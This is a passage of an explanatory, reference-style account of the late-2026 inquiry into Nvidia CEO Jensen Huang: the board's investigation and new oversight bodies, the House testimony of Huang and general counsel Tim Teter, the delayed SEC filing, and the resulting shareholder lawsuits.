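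Nvidia had already concluded in the notice that senior managers had failed to report their relationships as its policies required, and that "senior management failed to set an appropriate tone at the top." It did not name the managers, but Huang is very likely one of them. He had told the Senate the day before that he did not disclose the affair with the Megaspeed executive to the board. He presumably meant that he had kept it from the directors until the press reports, since he had reportedly admitted it to them by November 8.

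Nvidia classed these failures as material weaknesses in its controls over financial reporting, meaning there was a reasonable possibility that the company would miss a significant error in its accounts. An affair can affect accounting because auditors depend on senior managers to tell them the truth, and a hidden relationship with a customer or supplier can distort prices and contracts. Nvidia said investors could no longer rely on its January assessment of those controls, though it had found no resulting errors in its published accounts, according to Open Magazine's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing as Huang Inquiry Uncovers Financial Control Weaknesses*.

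The directors had to give this account because SEC rules require a company to explain a late report within one business day of the due date, which gave Nvidia until Monday, December 7. The board set no deadline for the investigation, but SEC rules may impose one. Nvidia's fiscal year ends on January 31, 2027, and its annual report, with an auditor's opinion on its controls, is due about two months later. An auditor would be reluctant to sign off while an inquiry into the honesty of senior management was unfinished. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires Huang to certify each quarterly and annual report, so he will have to certify the company's description of a failure in its senior leadership.

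### The oversight committee and the compliance officer

Besides the investigation, the board created two permanent checks on the company, the oversight committee and the post of chief compliance officer.

| | Investigating committee | Oversight committee | Chief compliance officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | November 8 | November 17 | November 23 |
| Task | Investigate the reports about Huang, later also Puri and export controls | Oversee national security policy, export control compliance and trade risk | Oversee compliance across Nvidia |
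| Who | Independent directors, whom Nvidia has not named in its announcements | Suzanne Nora Johnson (chair), Stephen Neal and John Dabiri | Nobody yet |
| Duration | Until the investigation ends | Permanent, meeting at least quarterly | Permanent |

The oversight committee's job is to examine how Nvidia sells its chips from now on, not to judge Huang. Nvidia wrote in its November 17 release that its national security and trade compliance teams would report directly to the committee, and to interim chief executive Colette Kress on day-to-day operations. The committee can meet without managers present and hire its own outside experts. By November 23 it was hiring a law firm with national security experience.

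The company did not say who would take over Kress's part of this arrangement when Huang came back, but presumably he did, as chief executive. If so, the direct line to the directors matters more than it did under Kress, because compliance employees can take doubts about a customer to Johnson's committee without going through Huang.

Johnson was a sensible choice as chair. She joined the board after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, so she has no past decisions about those sales to defend. Neal and Dabiri were directors the whole time Megaspeed was buying.

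The chief compliance officer will report to a different committee of directors, Nominating and Corporate Governance. That gives the officer some protection from Huang, but it also splits responsibility for export controls. The officer will oversee compliance across the company, while the teams that handle exports report to the oversight committee. Nvidia has not explained who would take charge if a shipment looked suspicious.

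### What Huang and Teter told Congress

The House interviews went ahead as planned. Members of the Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on China questioned Huang for almost 12 hours behind closed doors on December 1. They questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, on December 2. The committees later released both transcripts.

Huang denied that he had knowingly let chips reach China and said he had never thought the Megaspeed executive might be a spy. NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) reports that he also answered "I don't know" 122 times, both by the committee's count. He could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why it had stopped selling to the company, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). A chief executive with hundreds of customers might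 not know the number, but it is harder to believe that he never learned why his company cut off its largest customer in Southeast Asia, which was run by people he knew.

The committee's Republican majority wrote that summary, which on one important point is blunter than NPR's account of the transcript. The majority states that the Megaspeed executive had unmonitored access at least once to Huang's phone and computer in China, and that the devices held sensitive company information. NPR reports that Huang first said he did not believe she had had such access. When pressed, he said he believed he had once fallen asleep in Shanghai in 2024 with her and his devices in the room. His account shows that she had an opportunity to use the devices, but not that she did. It is still awkward for the directors, who on November 8 had no reason to believe that company secrets were compromised.

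Huang also testified, according to NPR, that he had told the directors the administration was willing to speak with them and reassure them about national security and his conduct. The offer had come from a phone call with Vice President JD Vance. Trump has said that the directors asked for the assurance, which may also be true if they asked after hearing of the offer. But Huang's account means that he told the directors about the evidence in his favor while he was under investigation.

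Teter said more, and his account was worse for Huang. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) describes a 2025 meeting at which Huang, two other Nvidia executives, the Megaspeed executive and a lawyer for her company discussed Singapore's investigation of her. Teter learned of the meeting by email and understood that his colleagues wanted him to find out what was going on. He spoke to the Megaspeed executive and a Megaspeed lawyer, then raised the matter with Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls. Kessler sent him to enforcement officials, who told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation.

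Lawmakers asked Teter whether Huang had wanted this done as a favor to her. Teter replied that one "must consider the possibility," but didn't claim to know. The possibility is serious whether or not she was a spy. If Huang used Nvidia's chief lawyer to help someone with whom he had an undisclosed relationship, he had the kind of conflict of interest that the company's policies exist to prevent. The investigation as the board first described it might have missed this, but the version Nvidia disclosed on December 4 clearly covers it.

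Teter testified that he had Nvidia block sales to Megaspeed in October 2025, though the company may not have told the manufacturers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia. He also said that in early 2026 he showed the draft security conditions for H200 chip sales to China to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, and passed their edits back to the government. He said he did this to help Kessler. If this account is correct, the Commerce Department needs to explain its role as much as Nvidia does.

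Teter disagreed with Huang's testimony on several occasions, according to *Nvidia's chief lawyer 'didn't know what Jensen Huang was thinking', transcript reveals* (Combs, 2026). Huang had repeatedly told the committees that Teter was responsible for export compliance and for checking customers. Brian Mast, the chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, took this to mean that "the buck stops" with Teter, according to *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026).

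John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the China committee, said Huang's "national security credibility has taken a serious hit" (Associated Press, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated*, 2026). Michael McCaul, another Republican, called Huang's alleged actions "borderline espionage" (Stanciuc, *Jensen Huang faces Congress behind closed doors and under oath*, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, pressed Huang on Nvidia's $25 million donation to Trump's ballroom project, made a month before the administration decided to allow H200 sales to China. Huang said the two were unrelated.

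Moolenaar and Mast released Teter's transcript on December 7 and called for further investigation and stronger export controls. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026), they thanked Teter for his "candor." Nvidia's directors had earlier said they were satisfied with Huang's candor. Both chairmen favor tighter controls, and they chose the excerpts published with the transcript. But Teter was under oath and had little to gain by embarrassing Huang, his boss.

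### Investigating a sitting chief executive

Teter's position shows why it is hard to investigate a chief executive who is still in charge. He told the House that he had "personal feelings" about Huang's reinstatement, partly because he believed Huang had withheld information from him. Kim's team will need to hear about that in detail, but Teter must give his account while Huang has power over his pay and job. Huang has also pointed to Teter as the person responsible for export compliance, so each man now has a reason to blame the other.

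Other employees have less protection than a general counsel. Many of Huang's roughly 60 direct reports must know something about his travel, his meetings or Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed. From November 12 to 23, they could have talked to investigators about a former boss who seemed unlikely to return. Now a manager who describes an undisclosed relationship or an odd instruction is informing on the current boss, whom the president of the United States helped to reinstate. This can make people careful even if Huang threatens nobody.

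Some records may also be hard to obtain. Huang testified that he routinely deleted his messages but could not recall whether he had deleted those with Trump. Investigators can often recover deleted messages from backups or from the other person's phone, but that person may be a government official or somebody in China. Huang also took personal devices to China, a choice Teter said he could not explain. Nvidia can copy and examine its own equipment, but it probably needs Huang's cooperation to examine his personal phones.

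The directors also have a stake in the outcome. Nvidia has not named the members of the investigating committee, but they must have voted to reinstate Huang, because the vote was unanimous. They have also twice declared confidence in him. If Kim finds that Huang lied to them, or that secrets did leak, he will also be telling his clients that they made a serious mistake. They would then have to decide whether to dismiss Huang, knowing that the share price fell by about a quarter during his absence.

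#### The safeguards

The investigation has real protections. Kim and his firm answer to the committee, so Huang cannot choose the questions or end the inquiry, and he has no right to read interview notes. The committee consists only of independent directors and can order employees to cooperate. Federal law forbids a listed company from retaliating against employees who report suspected securities fraud. A whitewash would also damage Kim's own reputation.

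The December 4 notice is the best evidence that these protections work. By then the inquiry covered far more than it had at the start, and the company had admitted a failure by senior management less than two weeks after reinstating Huang. A board that only wanted to end the matter would probably have limited the investigation to the foreign intelligence effort.

But Kim can't issue subpoenas, as he could in the Cuomo case, so he can't compel Megaspeed, its former executive or Puri, who has left Nvidia, to hand over documents or answer questions. Congress and the Justice Department can compel people within their jurisdiction, and their work may help him. His team can already compare the sworn statements in the House transcripts with the company's records. *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline* (Combs, 2026) reports that Nvidia gave Huang's testimony to Congress as one reason for delaying its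 report.

Kim is also better placed to judge Huang than to judge the board. Wachtell is known for advising directors, especially in takeover fights, and its clients here are Nvidia's directors. They are unlikely to ask the firm whether they should have noticed the problems with Megaspeed sooner, or whether they should have waited for it to finish before reinstating Huang. That leaves regulators and the courts to examine the directors' own conduct.

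### Government inquiries and lawsuits

The criminal investigation of Megaspeed continued after Huang's return. By December 2 the Justice Department had subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, meaning prosecutors wanted its evidence and were not then treating it as a suspect. Its status can change as documents come in. The SEC and state attorneys general also had open inquiries, according to *Nvidia investor sues board for damage caused by rehiring Huang*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

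The Energy Department has been cooler toward Huang than the officials who reassured the board. Energy Secretary Chris Wright confirmed on December 4 that Huang had held a security clearance through the department, which revoked it when he resigned. Wright said there were "no plans" to restore it. This doesn't contradict the assurance outright, because Huang can run a chip company without access to nuclear laboratory secrets. But Wright said the clearance had existed to help design computer systems for the government, and Huang has returned to his job without it.

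Shareholders began suing before Huang resigned. Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Over CEO's Fling With Suspected Spy* reports that the first suit, a proposed class action filed on November 9, accuses him and Nvidia of misleading investors about national security concerns and risks to the company's reputation. Around the time he resigned, another investor sued the directors and executives in a California federal court, alleging that they made $2 billion from insider trades while ignoring warning signs about his alleged affair, according to Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair*. A third suit, filed on November 18, claims that Nvidia's public filings and proxy statements were misleading in connection with Megaspeed. Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Shareholder Sues Jensen Huang and Other Officers and Directors* (2026) identifies it as a derivative suit, in which a shareholder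 sues on the company's behalf and the company receives any damages.

On December 4, the same day as Nvidia's notice to the SEC, a trust that owns Nvidia stock challenged the reversal itself by suing Huang and the directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery. The suit accuses Huang of breaching his duties by concealing the relationship, and the directors of breaching theirs by rehiring him. "NVIDIA’s business depends on the government’s trust," the trust's lawyers wrote. KFBK News Radio's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Huang's Rehiring* (2026) reports that they also accuse the board of acting on Trump's endorsement instead of completing a thorough investigation.

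The trust has a strong point about timing, since the board had said the investigation was unfinished. Winning damages from the directors will be much harder. Delaware lets companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness, and most large companies have done so. The trust would therefore probably have to show disloyalty or bad faith. It could argue that the directors were protecting themselves or giving in to the president. They would answer that they had met Huang several times, heard from senior officials and faced a collapsing share price. The claim against Huang looks more promising, because he has admitted he did not tell the board about the relationship.

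The trust must also show what the reinstatement cost the company. It suggests that damages might include a $290 billion share repurchase plan that the board authorized last year, on the theory that Huang's concealment had inflated the share price. Any such loss would have come from the concealment rather than the rehiring. However, the share price now helps the directors less than it did. On December 7 Nvidia traded at around $130, well below its close of about $155 just before Jones ruled out Huang's return, so the stock had lost much of its November 23 gain.

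Kim's findings could decide the case, which gives the directors another reason to be careful about publishing them. If they keep the findings private, the plaintiffs will probably ask the court for them, and Nvidia would likely reply that they are confidential legal advice.
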